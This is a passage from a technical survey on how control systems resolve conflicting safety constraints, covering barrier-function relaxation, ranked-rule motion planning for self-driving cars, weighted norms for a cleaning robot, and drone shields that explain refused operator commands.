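Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2021), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, let the gains change over time, because a gain that suits dry asphalt may make the program infeasible on a slippery road. Each adjustable gain becomes an extra state variable with its own input. A barrier condition keeps the gain from becoming negative, and another constraint pulls it back toward a preferred value. For the cart, the one-second rule comes from a plain no-collision rule and a first-stage gain of 1 per second. If that gain is allowed to rise at a rate r, the obstacle constraint becomes

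u ≤ 6r − 2

With r = 1/12, braking at 1.5 is enough, and both rules have a solution.

The relief is temporary, because the cart still cannot stop in time at 1.5. Xiao and colleagues prove that the machine never breaks the original constraint as long as it always has a permitted input. They guarantee solvable programs only where the original control problem has a solution, which it does not when the passenger is standing.

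### Protecting the most important rule

Lee, Kim and Ames (2023), in *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, keep the most important rule as a hard constraint and relax the rest when rules really conflict. They compare two versions. The relaxed version gives the less important rule a slack variable. The hierarchical version first computes the input the machine would use if the less important rule were the only one, and records how fast that rule's margin would then change. The final program penalizes departures from this rate while enforcing the more important rule in full.

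Because the controller's behaviour is sensitive to the weights, Lee, Kim and Ames make the penalty grow with the depth of the violation:

weight = γ₀(1 + Δγ·|h₂|) when h₂ < 0

where h₂ is the margin of the less important rule. They choose γ₀ and Δγ by drawing random pairs, simulating the robot with each and scoring how well it followed its path, how close it came to the goal and how much slack it used. If the weights were too large, the robot strayed so far from its planned path that it had difficulty returning.

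They tested both versions on an A1, a four-legged robot, whose planned path led through two restricted circles. One held boxes too heavy for the robot to move, so avoiding it had priority. The other was covered with artificial turf and had a lighter box at its centre. Both versions avoided the heavy boxes and reached the goal. The relaxed version walked into the lighter box, while the hierarchical version went around it. The top rule has no slack, so the method works only if the robot can always obey that rule within its input limits.

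With three or more rules, a single program that penalizes all the slack variables together no longer preserves the ranking, because several small violations of lower-ranked rules can outweigh one violation of a higher-ranked rule. Lee, Kim and Ames therefore solve one program per rule, starting with the highest-ranked, and hold each violation at the value found before moving to the next rule.

### Hundreds of constraints at once

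Ranking is harder for a machine with hundreds of similar constraints. Chen and colleagues modelled the body of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, as 19 spheres. Each sphere-obstacle pair needs its own constraint, as do 29 pairs of body parts that could collide. If a sphere comes within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, it must move away at 0.5 metres per second or faster.

Even a shelf can make these constraints conflict. When the robot's wrist is in a narrow gap between two boards, the constraints may require it to move away from both at once, which is impossible, even though the arm could slide out through the opening.

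The projected safe set algorithm works in two steps. It first finds the smallest total squared relaxation that makes the constraints solvable, regardless of the nominal command. It then holds the relaxed constraints fixed and finds the permitted input closest to that command. In the shelf example, the first step relaxes both constraints equally, so the wrist cannot move toward either board. The second step lets it slide out if the command points that way.

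Chen and colleagues compared this two-step method with a single program that penalizes slack and distance from the command together. They tested both on eight simulated tasks with 95 to 950 pairs of body parts and obstacles, running each task for 2,000 steps. Both methods violated the constraints far less than the controller that let the nominal command through. The two-step method usually had smaller violations, while the single program sometimes allowed larger ones so that it could follow its targets more closely. They then tried 54 weights for the single program, from 1 to 900,000. It could match the two-step method with the right weight, but that weight differed from task to task.

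The simulations also show that the share of solvable programs is a poor measure of safety. In many tasks, the unprotected controller had solvable programs more often than the two better ones. The simulated obstacles were not solid, so the unprotected controller's arms swung through them into open space, where fewer constraints applied. The better controllers kept the arms close to obstacles without touching them, and constraints conflict more often near obstacles.

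In a test with the real robot, a person wearing a headset steered its arms inside a cabinet with a tight opening and deliberately made risky movements. The filter had to relax some constraints but prevented collisions. But Chen and colleagues warn that once relaxation is necessary, "the safety violation cannot be bounded". Their claim that the method needs no tuning depends on giving every constraint the same weight. They suggest giving more weight to a powerful joint, for example, but leave how to set the weights to later work.

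### Dropping whole constraints

A designer may prefer that a machine break a few constraints completely rather than many slightly. If a delivery robot has to cross one of several restricted zones, entering each one slightly may be worse than crossing one and avoiding the rest. The designer then has to solve the maximum feasible subset problem, which is to find the largest set of constraints that the machine can satisfy together.

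With 50 constraints that the controller may drop, there are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, combinations to consider. Finding the largest subset that can be satisfied together is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve many other problems considered intractable. For example, a host who wants to invite as many people as possible, but no two who quarrel, faces a standard NP-hard problem that can be written in terms of constraints. Each person gets a number that is zero or more, and each quarrelling pair gets a hard constraint that their two numbers sum to at most 1. Each person also gets a soft constraint that their number is at least 1. Two people who quarrel cannot both meet their soft constraints, so the largest feasible subset of soft constraints gives the largest possible guest list.

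*Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (Lee, Rousseas and Panagou, 2025) therefore uses a rule of thumb based on Lagrange multipliers. A constraint's multiplier measures how much the objective would improve if the constraint were loosened slightly. It is zero for a constraint that does not affect the solution and large for one that keeps the machine far from its nominal command. As a program approaches infeasibility, some multipliers grow without limit, so large values show where a conflict is likely.

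At every time step, the algorithm starts with all the constraints, including any it dropped before, and tests whether they have a common solution. If not, it drops soft constraints and tests again until a solution exists. It first drops those that were already missing at the previous step, then the others one at a time, starting with the one that had the largest multiplier at that step. Once a conflict has passed, the first test succeeds and all the constraints apply again. An earlier algorithm of this kind never restored a dropped constraint.

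They simulated a robot that had to cross a field with 25 fixed and 25 moving zones, each 1.5 metres in radius, in 50 random layouts. The comparison included John Chinneck's method, which uses slack variables to find the constraint that contributes most to the conflict, and the earlier multiplier algorithm, modified to also restore constraints. The table gives the results, using the faster of two variants for each of these two methods.

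| | New algorithm | Chinneck's method | Earlier multiplier algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average computing time per step | 9 ms | 16 ms | 16 ms |
| Longest computing time | 30 ms | 126 ms | 41 ms |
| Average share of zones dropped | 4.9% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Largest share dropped at one step | 46% | 24% | 52% |
| Average time to reach the goal | 10.9 s | 11.2 s | 9.6 s |

The robot needed a new input every 50 milliseconds, so Chinneck's method was sometimes too slow. But the new algorithm dropped 23 of the 50 zones at its worst step, compared with 12 for Chinneck's method. An exact answer was also feasible for this robot because it has only two inputs. Each constraint's boundary is therefore a line in a plane, and some point where two lines cross always satisfies the largest possible set of constraints. The 55 constraints, including the hard ones, give at most 1,485 such points to check. The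 problem becomes hard only when the number of inputs grows along with the number of constraints.

Counting constraints also treats them as equally important. The algorithm drops constraints with large multipliers first, and these often belong to obstacles directly in the robot's way. In Lee, Rousseas and Panagou's formulation, dropping a constraint reverses it, so the controller must pick an input that breaks it. If the algorithm drops more constraints than necessary, the robot has to violate some it could have kept. The designer can protect essential constraints by making them hard. In their simulation, however, progress toward the goal was hard and every zone was soft. The car-following controller by Ames and colleagues did the opposite, giving up speed to keep its distance.

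### Lowering a shield's requirement

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues state in their 2025 survey that no shield can be computed if no safe action exists. The designer then has to require less safety, which for a shield with a probabilistic threshold means raising the permitted risk. If the available actions carry risks of 4, 7 and 20 percent and the limit is 2 percent, the smallest sufficient change is to raise the limit to 4 percent, which permits only the safest action. The smallest relaxation therefore selects the same action as the least-risk rule for dangerous states.

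A probability is easier to interpret than slack in a barrier condition, since anyone can understand that the accepted risk has doubled. But a designer can relax the requirement in ways that hide the change. With a 1 percent chance of a crash at each step, the risk is about 9.6 percent over ten steps and 4.9 percent over five. Shortening the period that the shield considers from ten steps to five would bring the calculated risk under a 5 percent limit without making the machine safer. A worst-case shield has no threshold to raise, so its designer must remove a rule or assume a milder environment, for example by leaving the strongest gusts out of the model.

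### Small violations and large harms

Zinage and Bakolas object that slack variables guarantee a solution but not a safe one. The optimizer measures a violation at one instant, so the size of the violation does not show how much harm will follow.

In the example of the cart with the standing passenger, minimizing the violation at each instant does not minimize the worst violation of either rule over the whole manoeuvre. With equal weights, the cart first brakes at 1.75, which breaks each rule by 0.25. If the controller keeps solving the same program, the cart brakes harder as it gets closer to the obstacle. After about 0.6 seconds it is braking at 2.71, and the violation of the passenger rule has grown to 1.21. The cart does not hit the obstacle, but it comes up to 0.29 metres closer than the one-second rule allows. If it had braked steadily at 2.69 from the start, it would have kept the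 one-second rule, and its hardest braking would have been slightly gentler.

Giving the obstacle strict priority does not solve this problem. The braking then starts at 2 but after a third of a second reaches the cart's maximum of 3, which is twice what the passenger rule allows. A controller that plans several seconds ahead could account for the whole manoeuvre, but it needs more computing time and a model that stays accurate for that long.

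The weights also reflect a judgement about whose safety matters more, and an engineer can make that judgement by accident. Suppose the engineer measures the obstacle margin in centimetres instead of metres. The safe set stays the same, but the obstacle violation becomes numerically 100 times larger and its square 10,000 times larger. With equal weights, the cart now brakes at almost exactly 2 instead of 1.75, and the passenger bears nearly the whole violation.

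Even with consistent units, equal violations can cause very different harm. Both of the four-legged robot's controllers had to relax the rule about the second circle, but the robot walked into the box under only one of them. Lee, Kim and Ames note that a much heavier box might have stopped the robot from reaching its goal. If a person had been standing there, the same numerical violation would have meant an injury.

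Proponents can reply that when rules conflict, any controller that produces an input favours one rule over another, even if it only repeats its last command. Written weights at least let others inspect and dispute the choice. The two-step methods also prevent the worst trade, in which the machine breaks a safety rule a little more to follow its command a little better. But when safety rules conflict with each other, the optimizer can only apply the weights it is given, and someone still has to justify those weights to the passenger.

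## View four: ranked rules should decide what is violated

A penalty weight is hard to justify to a passenger because it sets how much risk of a fall to accept in return for extra distance from an obstacle. Proponents of the fourth view prefer to rank the rules. The designer lists them in order of importance, and the machine plans a whole trajectory that breaks lower-ranked rules before higher-ranked ones. Anyone who can read the list can check which rules the machine will break first and object to the order.

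Ordinary traffic rules can conflict. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cite two official driving handbooks from Singapore. One suggests a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and the other prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If a vehicle is parked badly beside such a line, a self-driving car may have to break one of these rules to pass it, unless the lane is wide enough for both vehicles and the gap.

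Ranking whole trajectories also avoids two faults of the weighted controllers. Changing the units cannot change which of two trajectories violates a given rule more. The planner scores each trajectory from start to finish, so it counts any larger violation that follows a small one.

### Comparing trajectories rule by rule

A lexicographic order compares trajectories the way a dictionary orders words. The planner compares two trajectories on the highest-ranked rule first and chooses the one that violates it less, regardless of how much either violates the lower-ranked rules. It moves to the next rule only if the two are tied.

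Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, illustrate this with a broken-down car that blocks the lane. Their rules, from highest to lowest, are to avoid collisions, to make progress and to stay in the lane. They grade each violation in whole numbers, with 0 for full compliance. Three of their trajectories score as follows:

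| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay in the lane behind the car | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane and hit the car | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The collision rule eliminates the crash. The progress rule then favours overtaking, which scores 1 against 5 for staying behind, so the planner never compares the lane scores. If the lane rule ranked above progress, staying behind would win, and the car would wait for as long as the obstacle was there. A planner that added up the scores would also overtake, but it would rate crashing no worse than waiting, since both rows add up to 5.

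### Computing the least violating plan

A real planner has far more than three trajectories to choose from, and minimal-violation synthesis finds the best one without listing them all. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) explains the method for a car, building on an earlier algorithm by Jana Tůmová and others.

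The method starts with a finite model of the car's movements. Each state is a position and heading, and each transition is a short manoeuvre with a known duration. Labels record what is true in each state, for instance that the car is in the right lane or on the sidewalk.

The designer writes the rules in temporal logic. The sidewalk rule is

G ¬(anything, sidewalk)

where G means "always" and the pair describes the states before and after a transition. In words, no manoeuvre may ever end on the sidewalk. The designer then sorts the rules into priority classes and gives each rule a weight within its class. Reyes Castro and colleagues use three classes:

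| Class | Rule | Cost of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | Do not drive on the sidewalk | 1 per unit of time |
| 2 | Do not cross a solid centre line | 1 per crossing |
| 3 | Do not drive in the wrong direction | 1 per unit of time |
| 3 | Do not cross a dotted centre line | 10 per crossing |

They measure a violation by how much of a trajectory one would have to delete for the rest to obey the rule. A car that spends 6 seconds on the wrong side of the road gets a penalty of 6. Crossing a dotted line twice to get there and back adds 20. Overtaking a stalled car this way therefore gets a penalty of (0, 0, 26), with one number per class. Driving on the sidewalk for one second to get past it gets (1, 0, 0), which is worse.

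An algorithm computes these penalties with automata. The automaton for a rule reads a trajectory one manoeuvre at a time and tracks whether the rule still holds. Normally it has no transition for a forbidden manoeuvre, so it rejects any trajectory that contains one. The algorithm adds the missing transitions and gives each one a penalty equal to the rule's weight. The automaton then accepts every trajectory, and the lowest total penalty on any path through it equals the penalty for the violation.

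Next, the algorithm combines all the automata with the model of the car. Each state of this product consists of a state of the car and a state of every automaton, and each transition has a list of penalties, one per class. The best plan is the shortest path from the start to the goal, where a path's length is the sum of its lists, compared lexicographically. If several paths tie, the algorithm picks the fastest. A path that breaks no rules has a total of all zeros, so the same search finds such a path if one exists.

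The model would need infinitely many states to cover every position of a real car, so Reyes Castro and colleagues add randomly chosen states one by one and keep improving the path. They prove that the path converges to the best trajectory with probability one. In a simulation with all four rules, an early plan crossed a solid line twice and scored (0, 2, 48.1). With more computing time, the program found a plan that crossed it only once and scored (0, 1, 25.17). They also tested the method on an autonomous golf cart at about 10 kilometres per hour on a campus in Singapore. With the sidewalk, direction and dotted-line rules in force, the cart moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car and then returned to its own lane.

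The planner in this method considers only trajectories that reach the goal, which is not itself a ranked rule, and minimizes rule violations among them. It never drives through obstacles, because the model excludes those manoeuvres. But if every other route were blocked, it would drive along the sidewalk rather than wait. A designer who wants waiting to be an option has to include progress as a ranked rule, as Halder and colleagues did.

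The product can also become very large, because an automaton may grow exponentially with the length of its formula. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a 2021 shortcut for rules that a machine can break only by being in a forbidden state or making a forbidden transition. The penalties for breaking these rules can be attached directly to the transitions of the original model, and an ordinary route-finding algorithm can then find a plan. This class includes all the rules enforced in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition for self-driving cars.

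*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) describes a related method that uses rewards instead of a ranking. The robot earns a reward for each mission it completes, and the planner maximizes the total. The paper cites Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot may disobey an order if a human life is in danger. But maximizing a sum of rewards preserves such a priority only if the rewards are far enough apart. With rewards of 5, 3 and 3, a robot would abandon the most important mission if that let it complete the other two.

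### Rulebooks with unranked rules

A complete ranking must specify how every pair of rules compares, even when nobody has a good reason to prefer either. To avoid this, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rulebook, a set of rules in which one rule may rank above another, two may rank equally, or their order may be left open. Each rule assigns a violation score to every possible outcome. The team used rulebooks on nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

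One plan is then at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. In the example of the badly parked car in Singapore, suppose that avoiding collisions ranks above both keeping the one-metre gap and staying off the double white line, and that those two rules are not ranked against each other. The car could pass 40 centimetres from the parked car without touching the line, or keep the full metre and cross the line. Both plans are better than scraping the parked car. But neither plan ranks above the other, because each does worse on one rule without doing better on a higher-ranked one.

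The car still has to choose a plan. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) reports that Censi and colleagues went through all the complete rankings that fit the partial one. If the same plan wins under all of them, the missing priority does not affect the choice. For the parked car there are two complete rankings, and each favours a different plan. The number of rankings also grows quickly with the number of unranked rules, and ten unranked rules can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. When the rankings disagree, either a person must add the missing priority or the software will pick a plan for some incidental reason, such as which one it computed first.

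An incomplete rulebook does have the practical advantage that a designer can refine it for local law. Xiao and colleagues note that the basic priorities are often similar in different countries, so designers can start from a common rulebook. A Singaporean version could rank the white-line rule above the gap rule and leave everything else unchanged. Censi and colleagues identify which changes of this kind preserve the rulebook's existing constraints.

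### A barrier-function controller that relaxes rules by class

Xiao and colleagues combine a ranking with the CBF-QP. Every rule must belong to a priority class, and the classes are fully ranked. In one of their examples, avoiding collisions is in the highest class, lane keeping and the speed limit share the middle one, and comfort is in the lowest.

The controller first tries to drive the whole trajectory with every rule as a hard constraint. If the optimization problem becomes infeasible at any point, the controller starts again with the comfort rule relaxed. The next attempts relax the middle class of rules alone, then the middle class and comfort together. The controller relaxes the collision rule only if all of these attempts fail. Relaxed rules get slack variables, with heavier penalties for higher classes, while the limits of the motor, brakes and steering stay hard. At the end, the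 controller reports which rules it had to break, since some of the relaxed ones may have needed no slack.

Three classes require at most eight attempts, but each additional class doubles that maximum, so twelve classes could require 4,096. Each quadratic program usually takes less than 0.01 seconds to solve, but every attempt requires solving one for each time step of the trajectory.

Barrier functions also have to be smooth, and the distance between two rectangular vehicles is not. Xiao and colleagues therefore cover each vehicle with a row of equal disks and keep the disks apart. For a vehicle of length l and width w, without any additional clearance, z disks need a radius of

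r = √((w/2)² + (l/2z)²)

Covering a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide with one disk requires a radius of 2.42 metres, so the disk sticks out 1.52 metres on each side. With three disks, the radius is 1.17 metres and they stick out only 0.27 metres. Using too few disks would cause false conflicts with the lane rule on roads where the car easily fits.

The ranking controls which rules the controller relaxes, but any infeasible program triggers a relaxation, even if the only cause is an unsuitable gain. The controller might then relax a rule it could have kept, even the collision rule. It also minimizes the slack at each time step separately rather than over the whole trajectory.

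Investigators can use the same ranking to judge a trajectory after the event. Xiao and colleagues propose a test that fails a trajectory if their controller can find a better one from the same starting point. The better of two trajectories is the one whose highest violated class ranks lower. If both have the same highest violated class, the one with the smaller worst violation in that class is better. For example, a trajectory that scores 0.35 in the middle class is better than one that scores 0.4, and both are better than one that causes a collision. An investigator can repeat the test and see which rule decided the result. But the test would also fail a good trajectory if the controller found a slightly better one. Xiao and colleagues suggest a "provisional pass" for such cases, which would lead to further investigation.

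### Packing the ranking into one number

Solving one problem after another takes time, so Halder and colleagues turn the whole ranking into a single score. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, which applies to quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance, and measures how far a trajectory is from satisfying a rule.

The measure combines the size of a violation with its duration. If it counted only the greatest distance outside the lane, a car that overtakes and returns would score the same as one that never comes back. Counting only duration also led to a bad result in a simulation where the car had to make way for an ambulance. The car drove off the road and did not return.

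They then divide the violations of each rule into levels. In the example of the broken-down car, the collision rule has one level of violation, progress has six and lane keeping has three. In binary, these need 1, 3 and 2 bits. The program writes the levels side by side, with the highest rule on the left, and reads the result as one number:

score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

Overtaking and returning scores 5, staying behind the car scores 20, and hitting it scores 48. The lane rule can add at most 3 points, less than one level of progress. Progress and lane keeping together can add at most 27, less than a collision. The lower rules can therefore never outweigh a higher one, and the planner only has to minimize a single number.

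This is still a weighted sum, but the weights follow from the number of levels, so nobody has to tune them to preserve the ranking. It works because the number of levels is finite. Halder and colleagues point out that, in general, no single score can represent a lexicographic order of continuously varying violations.

To find a good trajectory, the program starts with a sequence of steering and acceleration commands and simulates up to 1,000 random variations of it. It shifts the sequence toward the variations with low scores and repeats this 20 times, with progressively smaller changes. Finite sampling cannot guarantee the best solution, but in 10,000 small test problems with known answers, the average score was 0.26 percent above the optimum.

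Halder and colleagues tested the planner with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of benchmarks for motion planning. The two highest-ranked rules had one level of violation each and the other ten had 31, so a score needed 52 bits. They compared the planner with the usual sequential method, which solves one problem per rule, starting with the highest-ranked.

| | Single score | Sequential method |
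|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a plan | 0.38 s | 4.9 s |
| Scenarios in which it found no feasible plan | None reported | 51.3% |

The sequential method often failed because it had to discard every sampled trajectory that did worse on an earlier rule. When it did find a plan, the two methods' plans were almost equally good. Even the faster planner, running on a powerful workstation, would have been too slow to produce a new plan for each 0.2-second simulation step in real time.

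Dividing violations into levels also loses information. Two trajectories may make different amounts of progress but fall into the same level, and then a lower-ranked rule decides between them. In the example of the broken-down car, one trajectory makes more progress than another but strays further from the lane. It is preferred if the exact progress figures are compared, but not if both trajectories count as level 1 for progress.

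To measure this effect, Halder and colleagues used a simple system with eight conflicting rules, for which they could compute the exact answer. In one case with five levels per rule, covering violations from 0 to 10, the planner violated each rule by an average of 0.9 more than necessary. It broke the second rule more than it had to, which allowed it to satisfy the third. More levels reduced the error, and once there were at least 40 in total, spreading them evenly over the rules worked better than giving more to the higher-ranked rules.

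### When outcomes are uncertain

All these planners assume that an action has a predictable result. When results are uncertain, a strict ranking is hard to apply, because almost every action carries a small risk of breaking the highest rule. A robot that ranks human safety first would have to accept guaranteed damage to itself to remove a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use weights instead. They model the surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various states with known probabilities. At every step, the robot chooses an action and also decides, for each rule, whether to keep or suspend it. Suspending a rule pauses its automaton and costs as much as the rule's weight. The planner minimizes the expected total

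Σ γᵗ · (weights of the rules suspended at step t)

where γ is a discount factor, here 0.99, that makes later violations count slightly less.

They tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four rules: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and do not let people get injured (40,000). With the cleaning rule alone, the robot could not comply all the time because its battery was limited. It suspended the rule now and then to recharge, which cost less than running out of power and never cleaning again. The other three scenarios involved real conflicts:

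| Situation | Cost of vacuuming | Cost of the alternative | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot | 200 | 2.97 for waiting until it evaporates | Waits |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn anyone | 200 | At least 5,001 for leaving it for one step | Vacuums and is damaged |
| Broken glass near a person on the phone | 200 | 103.96 for interrupting and then leaving the glass | Interrupts |

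The figure of 5,001 comes from multiplying the 12.5 percent chance that the person walks into the room by 40,000 and adding 1 for the dirty floor. Under these weights, the robot should accept damage to itself only to prevent an injury with a probability above 200/40,000, or 0.5 percent. A strict ranking has no such threshold. Critics may dispute the 0.5 percent figure, but they can calculate it from the weights.

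The robot's choice in the last row depends on the discount factor. Nearly all of the 103.96 comes from leaving the floor dirty forever, which contributes 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would contribute 1,000, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable. Their method also requires the probabilities in advance, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of rules.

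Sometimes the uncertainty comes from an opponent. *Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks* (Niu, Fu and Clark, 2018) considers an attacker who might, for example, jam a drone's radio link. The attacker observes the controller's strategy and responds to it, so the controller chooses the strategy that earns the most reward for completed tasks after that response. In the paper's case study, planning for the attacker let the system satisfy more of its specifications.

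### Trivial gains, tuned numbers and misplaced ranks

Critics of strict rankings object that they let a negligible gain on a higher rule outweigh any loss on a lower one. Halder and colleagues give the example of two trajectories whose costs on two rules are (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first is ranked better because its cost on the higher rule is 0.001 lower, although its cost on the lower rule is 50 times as high. This is one reason they use levels of violation, which let a planner treat speeding by 0.5 and by 1 kilometre per hour as the same violation.

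Levels solve only part of the problem. If one level ends at 1 kilometre per hour, speeding by 0.99 and speeding by 1.01 fall into different levels, and this tiny difference again outweighs all lower-ranked rules. Level 0 contains only perfect compliance, so leaving the lane by a centimetre is worse than any violation of a lower-ranked rule. A designer can write a tolerance into the rule, but that only moves the boundary. Levels do, however, limit the problem to a few known boundaries, where the designer can check whether the resulting choices make sense.

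Defenders of rankings object that weights need retuning for each scene. Halder and colleagues describe weights as highly dependent on the scenario and easy to misinterpret. The golf-cart method, which uses weights within its lowest class, illustrates the problem. Returning to the right lane between two obstacles means two extra crossings of the dotted line, which carry a combined penalty of 20, so the car returns only if this saves more than 20 units of time on the wrong side, however much traffic is coming the other way. Reyes Castro and colleagues chose the weight to prevent frequent lane changes, which is sensible on a quiet campus road but could be dangerous on a busy one.

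A ranking removes such weights between classes, but some tuning remains. Halder and colleagues still had to choose the range that each rule's levels cover, because some rules concern distances and others speeds or accelerations. They also had to set how much a violation's duration counts relative to its size. These numbers cannot reverse the ranking, but they affect which violations count as equal, and therefore when a lower-ranked rule determines the choice.

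A more serious objection is that an order fixed in advance may suit one situation but not another. The study by Halder and colleagues contains an example, although they do not present it as one. For the broken-down car, they rank progress above lane keeping, so the controlled car overtakes. In their list of 12 rules for general traffic, lane keeping is sixth, while the rules on keeping traffic flowing and arriving on schedule are tenth and twelfth. A car following this list would wait indefinitely behind the same broken-down car if it could not pass within the lane. Lane keeping also ranks above giving way at intersections, so the car would drive out in front of traffic that has priority if the only way to avoid doing so were to leave its lane slightly.

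Proponents can reply that a reader can find these problems by reading the list, which would be much harder with 12 interacting weights. The formulas behind the list are harder to understand, and Halder and colleagues mention user studies that question how well people can interpret them. But each rule also has a short plain-language description, and a reader can spot a questionable priority from the order of those descriptions.

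Designers can also write exceptions into the rules. In the list of 12, the safe-distance rule does not apply for the first two seconds after another car cuts in, and the traffic-flow rule does not apply behind a slow vehicle. A similar exception could let a car leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. But Halder and colleagues say that listing every combination of conflicting rules in advance is often intractable, which was a reason for using a ranking.

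They therefore run their ranked-rule planner only after an ordinary planner, and possibly a program that repairs its plans, has failed to satisfy every rule. Even then, they recommend that a safety operator or an automated checking system approve any deliberate violation before the car carries it out. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

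## View five: the operator's command should keep as much force as safety allows

In many machines, a person at the controls supplies the nominal command and notices every correction to it, whereas the safety operator in Halder and colleagues' scheme approves or refuses a plan before the car carries it out. Proponents of the fifth view accept that a filter may change the person's command when it conflicts with a hard constraint, but they want the person to keep as much influence over the result as safety allows. They ask for small, gradual corrections and for reasons the person can understand. Some also want the person to be able to override a limit in an emergency, which means the constraint is no longer strictly hard.

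The CBF-QP already selects the permitted input closest to the command. But it doesn't account for people changing their commands in response to what the machine does.

### The case for deference and the case against

Suppose a worker holds the joystick forward and the cart slows down because someone is standing in its path. If the worker doesn't know why, the natural reaction is to push harder. When the person steps aside, the constraint no longer restricts the command, and the cart accelerates far more than the worker originally wanted. The filter caused this error even though it met its constraint at every step.

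Pilots have had similar trouble with automation for decades. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) cites Donald Norman's finding that automatic systems can compensate for a growing fault while giving the crew too little information to diagnose it in time. It also cites David Woods and Nadine Sarter, who traced a class of aviation accidents to breakdowns in coordination between people and machines rather than to isolated faults or simple mistakes.

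The person may also have information that the model lacks. If the cart's sensor registers a hanging plastic sheet as a wall, the worker can see that the way is clear. A worker who cannot get past false obstacles will stop trusting the filter and may look for a way to disconnect it.

Opponents reply that an override defeats the filter's purpose because it removes the safety guarantee whenever someone uses it. The filter is meant to protect against the operator's mistakes, and people often feel certain even when they are wrong. If false obstacles are the problem, opponents would rather improve the sensor than let a tired worker decide which obstacles are real.

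Part of this dispute disappears if the filter can keep the operator's intended motion and change only its speed. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance* demonstrates this using a learned filter, with a remotely controlled robot arm and an open bag of sweets.

In this 2025 demonstration, when the operator held the bag by its base and pulled up sharply, the filter blocked the movement and the sweets stayed inside. The filter slowed side-to-side movements just enough to prevent a spill. This was not a user study, so it doesn't show how operators react to such corrections.

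### Showing the operator what is allowed, and why

A filter can avoid overruling people by telling them in advance which commands it will accept. In *Shield synthesis*, Könighofer and colleagues apply pre-shielding to a human operator, who sees a list of the safe actions at every step:

{a : δ(q, σ, a) ∈ W}

Here q is the current state, σ the latest information from the surroundings, δ the function that gives the next state, and W the winning region.

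The operator may still not understand why an option is missing, especially if the specification has thousands of states. The shield therefore gives an unsafe core as the explanation for each refusal. An unsafe core is a set of rules that together make the action unsafe in the current situation. If any rule were removed from the set, the remaining rules would no longer be enough to make the action unsafe.

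Könighofer and colleagues apply this to a surveillance drone whose operator chooses the next waypoint at each step. The mission has six properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Fly only to directly connected waypoints |
| P2 | Leave a zone with unreliable communication within 1 step |
| P3 | Leave a restricted zone within 2 steps |
| P4 | Visit no location on an adversary's path more than once in any 3 steps |
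| P5 | Visit a specified location within 7 steps after a ground sensor reports a target |
| P6 | Reach the landing site within 10 steps once the battery is low |

In one situation, the drone is at waypoint 11, inside the restricted zone. It can stay there or fly to waypoints 3, 10 or 12. Only 3 and 10 are outside the zone. If the drone has already spent two steps inside, the shield disables 11 and 12, and P3 alone is the reason.

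Unsafe cores are more useful when several rules together forbid a command. Suppose the battery is low, the drone has three steps left to reach the landing site, and the operator wants to visit a waypoint three links from the site, which would make the trip four steps. P6 alone doesn't forbid this, because without P1 the drone could fly straight to the landing site. The core is therefore P1 and P6 together, and the operator doesn't need to consider the other four rules.

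An operator who wants more detail can see a counterstrategy, which shows how future events could force a violation whatever the operator does next. A single sequence of events that defeats every response would be easier to follow, but it does not always exist and can take a lot of computation to find. Könighofer and colleagues use a heuristic to look for one, then summarize the possible continuations in a graph.

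To find the cores, their program computes a shield for every subset of the rules. Six rules have 63 non-empty subsets, and twelve have 4,095. The two largest combinations they timed had four rules each and took 0.9 and 12.5 seconds. They demonstrated the interface in a flight simulator but did not test whether its explanations help operators make better decisions.

A CBF-QP could give similar explanations, because the weights in the compatibility test show which constraints conflict. For the cart with a standing passenger, a display could show that the obstacle and passenger rules conflict.

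### When the list is empty

The list always contains at least one action while the drone is inside the winning region. If the battery drained faster than the model allows or a gust blew the drone off course, it could end up outside the region, where at least one possible event would leave the list empty.

Könighofer and colleagues do not specify a display for this case. If the interface followed their formula, it would disable every waypoint, including the current one, because staying put is also an action. The unsafe cores could show why each waypoint was disabled, but not which action is least bad. The drone would still be flying, so a designer has to add a rule for this situation, such as starting a backup policy if one still works, or showing the operator all the actions with the risk of each.

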